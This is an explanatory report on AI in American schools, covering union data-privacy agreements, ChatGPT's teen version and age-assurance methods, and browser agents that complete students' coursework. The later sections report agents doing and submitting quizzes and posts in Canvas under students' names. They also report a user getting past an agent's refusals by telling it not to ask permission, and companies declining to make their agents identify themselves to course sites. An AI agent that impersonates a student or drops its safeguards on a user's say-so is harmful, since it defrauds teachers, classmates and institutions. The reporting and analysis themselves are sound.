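Anthropic's agreement took effect on 10 November 2026. Its terms apply to the company's existing agreements with school districts, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026). They apply automatically to districts that use Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's free product for American school staff, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). This is an advantage over the Microsoft agreement, under which each district has to ask.

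The main data terms are similar. Anthropic may use student data only for authorised educational purposes, may not sell them or use them for targeted advertising, and must leave decisions about storage and deletion to schools. Educators stay in charge of important decisions, and Anthropic must explain in plain language what its products do and what their limitations are. Anthropic signed the same version of the National Academy for AI Instruction's standard as Microsoft, including the ban on training, the definition of an agentic feature and the exclusion of general-purpose products.

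The practical effect is different because Anthropic bars people under 18 from using Claude. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* states that the product is "not for students" and has no student accounts, and it refers students over 18 to the ordinary consumer terms. Schools may give access only to their own employees. The agreement therefore protects student data that teachers upload. It doesn't cover a tutor or agent that students use themselves, so it doesn't protect a 15-year-old who gets into Claude on a personal account.

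Agents can still handle students' data through a teacher's account. Claude for Teachers includes an agent called Cowork, and The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude for Teachers* reports that teachers can schedule recurring jobs, such as a daily review of assessments. An agent could then go through a class's results every morning without anyone starting it each time. The students would not be asked to approve this and might not know it was happening.

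Before the agreement, a commentary from the National Education Policy Center criticised Anthropic for encouraging teachers to upload student rosters, attendance records and diagnostic data. Anthropic now tells teachers with individual accounts not to include identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised it. The new agreement may also not cover these accounts automatically, because only the teacher accepted the terms and the district may have no contract with Anthropic.

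A district that did have a contract might recover very little money. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* limits most damages to $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Claude for Teachers is free until July 2028, so the limit would be $100 unless the new agreement overrides it. For public schools, Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) applies the law of the school's state to disputes and removes compulsory arbitration where that law forbids it, but it keeps the limit. A district's more useful powers would be to stop using the product and to ask for an order against further misuse.

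### What critics say is missing

Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks the Microsoft agreement places "an unfair burden on schools" and does too little to keep children safe. In comments that Common Dreams published, he argues that Congress and the states should have set industry-wide rules that attorneys general could enforce and individuals could sue under. He has a strong case on both points. The agreement depends on each district knowing about it and asking for it, and it binds only the companies that sign, so Microsoft's signature does not protect a school that relies on Google Classroom.

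The unions largely agree with Golin about legislation. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, presents the contracts as a response to the lack of federal and state rules, and told reporters that the union would keep pressing for laws. In September she said the union was negotiating with OpenAI. The unions and Golin disagree mostly about whether a contract is worth having in the meantime. It probably is, as long as districts don't take it as proof that a product is safe.

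Kelly Clancy, a New York City parent who campaigned for a pause on AI in the city's schools, told Keierleber that the standard was "a giant nothingburger". She objects that it doesn't properly address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being. This is a little harsh, given the ban on companions and the requirement to assess content about self-harm and other dangers. But the agreement has no test of whether a product helps students learn, and it sets no minimum age for users.

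Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, helped announce both agreements and still supports New York City's one-year ban on student use of AI. He told Sparks that teachers already trained in AI should examine the products "before we ever think about lifting" the ban.

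## ChatGPT for Teens and the debate over checking ages

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, is a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17 with personal accounts, free or paid. Google and Microsoft rely on schools to label students' accounts by age, but no school administers personal ChatGPT accounts, so OpenAI has to work out for itself which users are under 18. It does so partly by analysing how people use ChatGPT. Users it judges to be adults get the adult version of ChatGPT, which can now browse the web, work in other apps and, for some subscribers, buy things.

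### What the teen version adds

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. They keep the same account and much the same chatbot, with stricter content rules and some study tools.

The main study tool is Study Mode, which takes a student through a problem with questions, hints and short checks instead of giving the answer. A student who asks for a finished essay on the First World War may see a reminder suggesting Study Mode. The student can ignore it, as Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* points out.

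iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours, homework nudges* describes Study Mode as the default for homework, but this overstates it. In OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the setting that starts new chats in Study Mode is off by default. A teenager or a linked parent can also schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in that mode. The schedule doesn't apply to Projects, which are folders of related chats, so a student could probably avoid it by opening the chat in a Project.

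The content rules cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual material. The chatbot is also not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A 2025 test gave OpenAI reason to tighten these rules. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them about the risks but still gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The test took place a year before the teen version came out, so it can't show how well the new rules work.

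Parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's since September 2025, when OpenAI announced the feature in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). A linked parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off features such as voice, image generation and memory. The parent can't read the conversations, but may get an alert about a serious safety concern. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that employees review flagged content first and that the company aims to alert parents within an hour.

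Linking parent and teen accounts is optional, and either person can unlink them at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent receives a notice and loses control of the settings. Internet Matters' *ChatGPT parental controls* warns that children can also avoid the controls altogether by using ChatGPT without logging in.

OpenAI presents the teen version as help for studying outside the classroom and directs schools to ChatGPT for Teachers, which institutions manage. This division makes sense for OpenAI but works less well for schools, because students use their personal accounts for schoolwork. Those accounts also have weaker data terms. OpenAI may use a teenager's conversations to improve its models unless someone turns that setting off, while Google promises not to do this with chats on school accounts, and the unions' contracts forbid it for the products they cover. A student who pastes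 a draft into ChatGPT because the school has blocked Gemini therefore loses some protection.

### Which agents a teenager can use

OpenAI's rules on teenagers and agents are spread over several pages, and not all of them are up to date.

The clearest age limit is on ChatGPT agent, a browser agent from 2025, for which OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) gives a minimum age of 18. OpenAI last updated that page in July 2025, a year before it launched a newer agent, ChatGPT Work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* indicates that the desktop app includes Work on every plan.

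Teenagers can use Work. The parental controls include two switches for it, both on by default. One lets Work visit public websites with a "cloud browser" that runs on OpenAI's computers, and the other lets code that Work writes connect to online services. A 14-year-old can therefore have a browser agent without anyone turning it on. The older minimum age of 18 may apply only to ChatGPT agent, or OpenAI may have forgotten to change it.

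It is less clear whether a teenager's agent can get into a school's learning management system. OpenAI says in its index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, that the cloud browser can handle tasks on websites where the user signs in, but its description of the parental controls mentions only public websites. If teenagers can also use the browser on sites that require signing in, the agent can probably get into a school's system.

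OpenAI warns that once a user signs the older agent in to a website, it can reach emails, files and account settings, and that prompt injection could expose them. The safeguards include asking for confirmation before high-impact actions and making the user watch the agent on certain sites. The parental controls don't add an approval step for teenagers, such as asking a parent before Work submits a form.

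Some of the protections also apply only to ordinary chats. Parents get alerts about eating disorders, and about violence that led to a conversation being ended or an account being suspended, only from those chats. Study Mode's default settings cover the "main ChatGPT experience", which most likely excludes Work. A student who would have to dismiss Study Mode to get an essay from the chatbot at five o'clock might instead switch to Work and ask for the same essay as a finished document.

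Engadget advises parents to ignore the two Work switches for now, because few teenagers are likely to use the agent. This seems like poor advice, since turning them off takes a minute and the students most likely to find the agent are those trying to avoid homework. Parents should turn off both, because blocking only network access for code leaves the cloud browser, search and connected apps working.

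Connected apps let ChatGPT read from and act in other services. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) reports that one for Apple's iCloud Mail can search a user's messages and send email. Teenagers can use at least some of these apps, because OpenAI mentions a plugin directory on their accounts. But neither the parental controls page nor *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI's main help page for the teen version, lists the apps that under-18s can connect or gives a rule on whether those apps may send messages for them.

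In the United States, eligible teenagers can connect Apple Health and supported medical records to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. The feature is on by default, but ChatGPT receives no data until the teenager chooses a source, signs in and grants permission. Some healthcare providers require a parent's permission or don't support access by teenagers at all. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can turn the feature off, which also deletes the synced data, but cannot see the records or the conversations about them. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, the restriction ends and the teenager can reconnect the records.

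This may well help a 16-year-old with diabetes understand a test result. But it puts medical records in the same account as homework, and that account may also have a browser agent.

OpenAI has retired Atlas, its separate web browser, so Atlas no longer matters for students. The table of teen protections still lists a safe-search setting for it.

### Dots

OpenAI announced its most autonomous consumer product, a personal agent called a dot, in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026. A dot keeps working when the user is away. It has its own computer, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and works in the apps its user connects. More than 4,000 apps are available, according to the Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

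Users decide what a dot may do by itself, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television has dropped in price since the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy on its own, then starts a refund request once the user approves.

Dots were at first available only on the expensive Pro plan. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now also sign in to websites with a password manager, and that American Plus users are getting Wallet, a feature for completing purchases in ChatGPT with the user's approval.

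Teenagers can have paid plans, so a 16-year-old with Plus might expect to get a dot. OpenAI doesn't mention dots or Wallet on its help page for the teen version or its page about parental controls, and it lists no switch for parents to control them. OpenAI should state a minimum age for both where parents will look for it. Meta should do the same for Muse, its competing agent. Parents shouldn't assume that the age limit for a company's chatbot or social network also applies to its agent.

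### Seven ways to establish an age

Any such limit depends on knowing which users it applies to. OpenAI combines several of the seven main methods of age assurance.

The simplest way to check age is to ask for a birth date. This reveals very little about the user, but it fails whenever a child lies. Children have an obvious reason to lie, since users must be 13 to have an account and 18 to get the adult version.

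A parent can vouch for a child by linking accounts. Linking tells the company who is related to whom and works well in families where the parent sets up the account. But OpenAI's instructions for linking involve only an invitation by phone or email, with no proof that the other person is a parent, so a student could probably link to a willing older cousin. The method doesn't help teenagers whose parents don't use ChatGPT or don't know their child uses it.

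Age prediction doesn't require anyone's cooperation. OpenAI began a global rollout in January 2026, as it prepared to allow adult content in ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). The system uses the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of the user's conversations. OpenAI already held this data, but it now uses it for a new purpose, for adults as well as teenagers.

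A teacher who asks about homework every afternoon may look like a student to an age-detection system, while a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT late at night to help run a small business may look like an adult. A new account also gives the system little information. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes the launch as covering every under-18 OpenAI "can detect", which is more accurate than saying it covers every under-18.

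Adults whom OpenAI wrongly places in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, an outside company, usually with a live selfie or an identity document. Biometric Update, a trade publication, notes that age prediction therefore still relies on conventional verification as a backup. This process doesn't correct the opposite error, because a 15-year-old whom the system has taken for an adult has no reason to appeal.

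In face estimation, software guesses a user's age from a photo or video. Users don't have to give a name, but they do have to show their face to a company they may never have heard of. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024 and found that the better ones were off by about three years on average on visa application photos. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Such programs can tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but they can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Companies can reduce the number of minors who pass by requiring an estimated age of, say, 25, but then many adults aged 18 to 24 have to show a document.

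An identity document gives an exact birth date, and comparing its photo with a selfie makes it harder to use someone else's, but this method also reveals the most personal information. OpenAI says it receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the document or selfie, which Persona deletes within seven days. Users can cover the document's number before uploading it. These precautions are sensible, but users still have to trust another company with their documents. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor used to review age appeals. Document checks also exclude adults who have no suitable ID.

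A phone or app store can send an app the user's age range. Apple, for instance, lets parents share a child's age range with an app instead of the birth date. The app learns very little, and the family enters the age only once. But the signal is only as accurate as the age someone typed when setting up the device. It also fails on a shared tablet, or when the student opens ChatGPT in a browser on a laptop that doesn't send one.

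The last method is to use school rosters, since schools usually know students' birth dates. Administrators can use them to set the age labels on Google and Microsoft accounts, but rosters don't help when a teenager signs in to ChatGPT with a personal email address.

### What the errors add up to

OpenAI admits that its age prediction is "not perfect" but doesn't give an error rate on its page about the system. A hypothetical example can still show the effect of such errors. Suppose ChatGPT had 1,000,000 accounts, minors held 10% of them, and the predictor caught 90% of the minors but wrongly flagged 5% of the adults.

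| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All accounts | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The predictor would miss 10,000 minors and restrict 45,000 adults. Although it classifies 95% of adults correctly, a third of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. This is because there are nine times as many adults as minors. If minors held only 5% of the accounts, more than half of those flagged would belong to adults.

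OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but this would also restrict more adults. A hypothetical stricter setting that catches 96% of minors and flags 12% of adults would miss 4,000 minors instead of 10,000, and restrict 108,000 adults instead of 45,000. It would restrict 10.5 more adults for each additional minor it caught. The stricter setting would therefore be worth using only if missing a minor does more than 10.5 times as much harm as restricting an adult.

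The same reasoning gives a rule for a single account. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a minor, *M* the harm of missing a minor and *A* the harm of restricting an adult. The company should restrict the account when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If missing a minor is 4 times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict accounts with more than a 20% chance of belonging to a minor. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%.

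*A* is fairly small for most people. A wrongly restricted adult loses some content and features until they send Persona a selfie. Many find this annoying, some seriously object to it, and some can't complete the check.

*M* depends on what the product can do. A minor whom the age check misses can come to serious harm even with a chatbot, as the watchdog's test suggests. An agent could also cause harm outside the chat by spending money from a parent's saved card, sending a cruel message to a classmate or handing in an essay, and some of these actions affect people who never used the product. Asking for approval helps when the agent makes a mistake, but not when a 14-year-old wants the purchase and presses "yes". As ChatGPT gains these functions, *M* rises and *A* probably rises less, so a threshold that was reasonable for a chatbot may be too lenient for an agent.

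OpenAI could keep the age predictor as it is for chat and ask for stronger proof only when someone turns on purchases or outside messages. That would probably be better than a stricter threshold for everyone. In the example, if one in ten of the 865,000 accounts treated as adult wanted those functions, 86,500 people would have to prove their age, and the other 778,500 would not have to show a face or a passport.

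Errors can also remove protections a parent has already set up. When OpenAI identifies a linked account as belonging to someone aged 18 or older, it ends the parental link and the safety alerts, and turns off the teen protections. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes this transition as automatic and still rolling out. OpenAI notifies both the teenager and the parent, but if it has made a mistake, the parent can't restore the controls alone. The teenager has to accept a new invitation from the parent, and it is also up to the teenager to complete the age check that would correct the account. It would be safer to require proof of age, or the parent's agreement, before ending an existing link.

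### The case for checking and the case against

Child-safety groups mostly want companies to do more for users they have already identified as teenagers. Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that memory is one of ChatGPT's "most attachment-driving design features", because users are less likely to form a relationship with a chatbot that remembers less about them. OpenAI leaves memory on by default for teenagers except in some regions. Remembering which classes a student takes makes an agent more useful, but the agent doesn't need to remember their worries about a friend as well.

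OpenAI says teenagers need their own version of ChatGPT. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the company wants to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material. This is a reasonable aim for a group that includes both 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, but it makes the company depend more on its age estimates than it would if everyone had the same cautious defaults.

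Privacy and free-speech groups object to age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argues that laws requiring proof of age burden every adult who wants to read or speak online, end anonymity and create collections of documents that thieves could steal. These objections are strongest for identity documents and weaker for an age band supplied by a phone, which reveals little. Predicting age from conversations falls in between, because most people don't have to show a document but the company has to analyse what they talk about. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and divorce, and may not expect those topics to be used to estimate their age.

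The objections about speech are also somewhat weaker when a company checks age only for certain actions. A person who has to prove their age before asking a question about abortion or politics may decide not to ask it. Proving age before giving an agent a payment card burdens speech much less, and shops and banks already ask for more than proof of age. Sending email is a harder case because it is a form of speech.

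### Laws that reach AI services

Lawmakers have mostly written age rules for harmful content, social media and chatbots that simulate friendship. The main laws below can apply to an AI service, but they don't set a minimum age for an agent that sends email or hands in homework.

California's Senate Bill 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, the law doesn't by itself require operators to find out users' ages.

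Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, addresses that problem at device setup. The version the governor signed in October 2025 requires operating systems and app stores, from January 2027, to ask for an age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age band to apps. The law treats an app developer that receives the age band as knowing the user's age range. It doesn't require an identity document, so users reveal little about themselves, but it relies on whoever sets up the device to be honest.

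Texas went further with a law that would make app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent each time a minor downloads an app. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. Texas appealed. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court had upheld a different Texas law, which requires pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. That decision concerned material that minors have no right to see, so it doesn't settle whether a state can require the same check for a chatbot that mostly answers questions about schoolwork.

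Courts can also impose duties on individual companies. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks since July 2025 for services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, doesn't accept a stated birth date as highly effective, but it accepts facial age estimation and photo ID if the company uses them well. The Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but it left out some others. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

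The European Union's Digital Services Act requires any online platform accessible to minors to protect their privacy and safety. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this, along with a design for an app that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. The Act's definition of a platform centres on services that spread users' content to the public, so it fits a social network better than a private conversation with a chatbot. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, though younger teenagers could use them with a parent's consent.

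Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media services since December 2025. That law covers services whose purpose is to connect people, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot. Since March 2026, however, separate industry codes have required chatbot providers to check users' ages where the chatbot could produce sexual material or content that encourages self-harm. iGeeksBlog reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT for Teens to be fully available in Australia on 8 September, three weeks after the launch elsewhere.

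## Browser agents that complete a student's coursework

A browser agent with access to a student's learning management system can find an assignment, do the work and hand it in while the student does something else. In 2025, several American educators recorded agents doing coursework in Canvas, Instructure's learning management system. In February 2026, an entrepreneur launched Einstein, an agent designed specifically to do coursework. Nearly all the evidence comes from colleges, but many schools use the same software. Instructure claims 40% of American school districts as customers, according to The Verge's *Tech companies don’t care that students use their AI agents to cheat*.

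### The demonstrations in Canvas

David Wiley, who works on open educational materials, anticipated such agents more than a year ahead in *An “AI Student Agent” Takes an Asynchronous Online Course* (2024). He argued that the necessary parts already existed, since some programs could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard and language models could pass difficult exams. Wiley tried a toy version on his laptop and estimated that one course would cost well over $100. A free model running on the laptop was slower and less accurate. He thought students would very likely have such an agent by autumn 2025.

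Wiley set OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to complete online homework in Canvas. According to *AI Agents*, a University of Missouri System guide for teaching staff, the agent signed in, looked up what was due, completed a quiz and handled a short written assignment. The guide doesn't mention the agent refusing or asking for help, and it describes nothing after the written assignment.

Tim Mousel, who helps run a group of instructors looking for ways to make courses harder for agents to complete, posted a video at around the same time. He gave his agent the broader task of logging in, finding the assignments that were due and completing them. Mousel describes it as completing a course, and again there is no report that it stopped partway.

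Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin in California, tested Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent. She used its student mode in a free Canvas account with no real student data. The agent "jumped right into completing quizzes", Mills writes in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*. She also tried quizzes and discussions with Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since retired.

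Agents sometimes refused academic work, but not consistently. The Verge reports that Mills got around these refusals in Atlas by telling it to submit assignments without asking her permission. An approval step does not prevent this kind of use when the user wants the agent to do the homework.

In another test, Yun Moh, who designs college courses, gave ChatGPT agent an exercise meant to help classmates get to know each other. It posted an introduction as Moh.

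These tests show that agents could do the work, but not how often students used them or what grades the work would have earned. Agents in 2025 were slow and sometimes got stuck. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these problems are probably much smaller now. By August 2026, the *New York Times* was reporting that students could hand whole online courses over to agents, including recorded lectures and class discussions.

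### What is new compared with copying from a chatbot

Students could already paste an assignment into a chatbot and copy out the answer, but they had to open the assignment and usually saw the question and at least some of the reply. They might notice, for example, that the chatbot's essay on the First World War ignored one of the readings. A student who tells a browser agent to do everything due today may not even know which subjects the work covered.

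Mills therefore doubts that better assignments will solve the problem. She thinks teachers should make tasks more interesting or connect them to students' own lives, but this can't motivate a student who never sees the task.

An agent also leaves different evidence because it works inside the student's account. Canvas records a login, page views, a quiz attempt and a submission under the student's name. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026), a position paper from a competitor of Canvas, says agents "look identical to normal student activity".

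Detection is hard because a click by a student and a click by software acting for the student can send the same request to a website. The request shows which account wants which page, and when, but not whether a person or software clicked. A site's operators can look for unusual patterns, such as several quizzes finished within minutes. Technical staff at Moh's college tried this, but Moh told The Verge that agents were "extremely elusive to identify" because their behaviour varies.

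An unusual pattern is also weak evidence against a particular student. Some students do a week's work in one evening, and others use dictation or accessibility software that may make their clicks look mechanical. If 1,000 honest students each hand in five pieces of work a week and a detector wrongly flags 2% of those pieces, the school would have 100 false alarms every week. The University of Missouri System warns that paranoia threatens a teacher's relationship with students at least as much as AI does.

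Agents can also affect classmates, who may spend half an hour answering a discussion forum post that an agent wrote. Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, recalled asking whether she was interacting only with robots, according to *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### The Modern Language Association's statement

The Modern Language Association (MLA), which represents American scholars and teachers of languages and literature, warned in an October 2025 statement that agents could complete assignments "without any student involvement". It asked lawmakers, educators and the makers of learning management systems to work together so that institutions could block agents when they needed to. It also asked for teachers to take part in decisions about AI in education.

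The MLA's statement describes a possible future in which AI writes the assignment, an agent submits AI-written work and another AI system marks it. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, finds this loop interesting because it would isolate the human work in each step. He may be right, but in the MLA's example the student does none of the work.

Mills and Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor at the University of Virginia, belong to the task force that drafted the statement. They explain their reasons in the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025). Kirschenbaum worries that universities are handing their main functions to outside companies, and wants to slow this down. Mills noticed that teachers who disagreed about almost everything else about AI agreed on this. She accepts that students will still find ways to cheat, but objects to companies making fraud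 easy and cheap and leaving teachers to deal with it.

The MLA asked for the option to block agents rather than a universal ban, so teachers could still allow students to use them. At the end of October, a faculty committee at Foothill College (2025) in California proposed a more specific request, that Instructure detect and block agents and give administrators tools to monitor them. The next month, California Virtual Campus, which supports online courses at the state's community colleges, reported in *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) that it had also raised the matter with Instructure's executives.

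Mills hoped that school organisations, parent-teacher associations and teachers' unions would join in. None of these groups can compel a company to act. The unions' later contract with Microsoft restricts agents that submit work, but it probably doesn't cover most browser agents.

### Einstein and its critics

Advait Paliwal was 22 when he launched Einstein in February 2026. He had dropped out of a master's course in computer science at Brown University two years earlier, according to an *Inside Higher Ed* report excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).

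NeuroDojo's *Artificial intelligence agent takes your class for you* (2026) quotes the website of Einstein, an AI agent with its own virtual computer and browser. The student linked a Canvas account once, during setup, and the agent could then watch videos, read documents, type answers and submit forms. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* adds attending lectures, writing papers, taking tests and joining discussions. These were the developers' claims, and 404 Media doesn't report testing them. If they were accurate, Einstein belonged at the highest of the four levels of autonomy, where the agent acts alone.

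Paliwal argues in his defence that machines free people from work they should never have had to do. He compares students to carriage horses, which he says became "a lot more free" when cars arrived. He questions whether memorising things to perform a task counts as education, and whether schools and universities help people or harm them. He believes that society has taught people to value themselves by their output, and that AI is already putting graduates out of work. He says that he tried to change his university as a teaching assistant, but that politics got in the way. He now thinks institutions will change only when somebody forces them to face what AI can do.

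Kirschenbaum agrees with part of this. He told 404 Media that universities have come to treat education as a transaction in which students pay tuition and receive a credential, which lets an agent complete the transaction for them. He called Einstein "symptomatic" and doubted that anyone would still be discussing it in a year, but he expected similar tools to reach secondary schools too. He has seen taking devices out of the classroom work as one response. Colleagues who did this told him that nearly all their students were grateful.

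Mills calls using such an agent cheating and academic fraud. She understands Paliwal's frustration with education but is more concerned about students who can study only online, often because they have jobs or children. If employers stop believing that online students did their own work, honest students' qualifications lose much of their value. In 2023, 57% of the courses offered by California's community colleges were fully online.

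Paliwal is right that an assignment may be pointless if nobody cares who does it. But his comparison with horses works badly for a 14-year-old's schoolwork. A car gets people to their destination better than a carriage does, but a school essay is mainly useful as practice for the student who writes it.

### What the companies say, and what they have changed

Moh asked Instructure to block agents that log in on behalf of students. The company marked the request "Will not consider" and took nearly a month to send a fuller reply. It said it would support work against cheating but would not let "the fear of misuse" hold back new technology. A spokesperson, Brian Watkins, later told The Verge that Instructure "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and can't control software on a student's own device.

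Another user repeated the request in *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*. Renee Carney of Instructure replied that institutions could already restrict access tokens, which let a script connect to Canvas without using its web pages. For agents working in a student's logged-in browser, she recommended lockdown browsers for important exams and assignments that AI does less well. She also said Instructure was talking to its AI partners about misuse.

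Those partners include some of the companies whose agents do the coursework. Axios' *OpenAI's new Canvas deal pushes AI deeper into schools* (2025) reports that Instructure agreed to put OpenAI's technology in Canvas, where schools could already use models from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. These deals give Instructure a way to ask for safeguards, but may also make it reluctant to insist on them.

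The main changes in Canvas since then have been new agents from Instructure itself. *IgniteAI Agent now available for instructors in the U.S. and Latin America* describes one for teachers, which administrators can turn on for particular departments or courses. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* describes Project Athena, a study coach for students that makes quizzes and study guides from their assignments and deadlines. A good study coach may reduce the temptation to cheat, but students can still use a different agent.

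Perplexity has been the least apologetic. In an October 2025 advertisement, an actor told students that Comet could take quizzes for them. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, shared a video of the agent doing someone's homework with the comment "Absolutely don't do this." A spokesperson told The Verge that people have used every learning tool since the abacus to cheat, and that cheats only cheat themselves. The second claim ignores the effect on classmates and teachers. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) contrasts Perplexity with Chegg, a homework company that kept insisting it only helped students study.

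OpenAI says AI should support learning. Leah Belsky, its vice president of education, said ChatGPT should not be an "answer machine", and OpenAI added Study Mode in July 2025. It has since released the teen version of ChatGPT, but teenagers can also use its Work agent.

Google first clashed with teachers over a "homework help" button in Chrome, which let students run an image search on anything in the browser, including a quiz question. Google paused the button in September 2025 after complaints and said it had only been testing a shortcut to Lens, its visual search tool. It later barred under-18s from using auto browse, which is the clearest restriction any of the four companies has set.

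According to *Six Words and a Login*, by the blogger rawveg, the *New York Times* found in August 2026 that none of the AI companies stopped its agents from logging in to learning management systems. ChatGPT, Gemini and the writing assistant Grammarly all agreed to write a student's paper. Educators had asked the companies to have their agents identify themselves on course sites, but the companies had declined. Perplexity said that identifying its agents "would put the student's privacy and security at risk".

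### How much evidence there is from secondary schools

There is very little evidence on school students using browser agents to complete their coursework. The Canvas demonstrations, the MLA statement and most of the reporting on agents concern colleges. No survey measures how many school students do this, and no published figures show how often schools catch it.

The closest school case involves an assistant that answers questions but leaves the student to enter the answers. In The Markup's *His students suddenly started getting A's* (2025), the teacher Dustin Stevenson suspected cheating but couldn't see how students were doing it until one of them showed him the latest version of Google Lens in Chrome. A student could place a bubble over a question in a digital test and get an AI answer in a sidebar, without leaving the page or typing anything. The case shows how a small change to a browser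 can defeat a school's tests before the teacher has heard of the change.

Other evidence concerns AI and homework in general. *AI School Daze* cites a 2025 survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT exam, in which 84% of American high school students used AI for homework. That figure includes students who asked a chatbot to explain one sentence. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the United States are rethinking homework or giving it up.

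Most American states have published guidance on AI in schools, but Altavena (2026), in *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help*, found that few included concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating.

The college evidence is a good guide to what an agent can do in a school's Canvas account, because the software is much the same, but schools can't rely on it to predict how many students will use one. The *New York Times* found the problem mainly in courses without live classes, while most school students see their teachers nearly every day. A teacher who has watched a student struggle with paragraphs all term will probably notice if that student hands in a perfect essay. Schools should check their online courses first, because students in those courses are in a similar position to the college students.

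### Testing the remedies

Mills wants AI companies to stop their agents from completing work in student accounts. Google's auto browse may hand control back to the user for a payment, and an agent could do the same when it reaches a graded quiz or a submit button. It could still list deadlines or read an assignment aloud. The refusals of 2025 were weak because users could talk the agent out of them, so a dependable rule would have to be built into the software around the model.

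Such a rule would sometimes block legitimate use, since some teachers want students to try agents. It also wouldn't stop a determined student. One reader of Mills's essay objected that small companies would use freely available models to fill the gap. Watkins (2026), in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience*, points out that anyone can now get AI to write a cheating tool. Even so, many students use whatever is already on their laptop, and if the largest companies refused, those students would at least have to look for something else.

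Labelling requests from AI agents would let schools decide how to handle them. Blackboard supports a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, under which each request from an agent carries a digital signature. The AI company creates the signature with a secret key, and the learning management system checks it with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from that company's agent. A school could then block the agent, allow it in one course, or record that a student had used it. Blackboard has promised to build tools for administrators if AI companies adopt the standard or a similar one.

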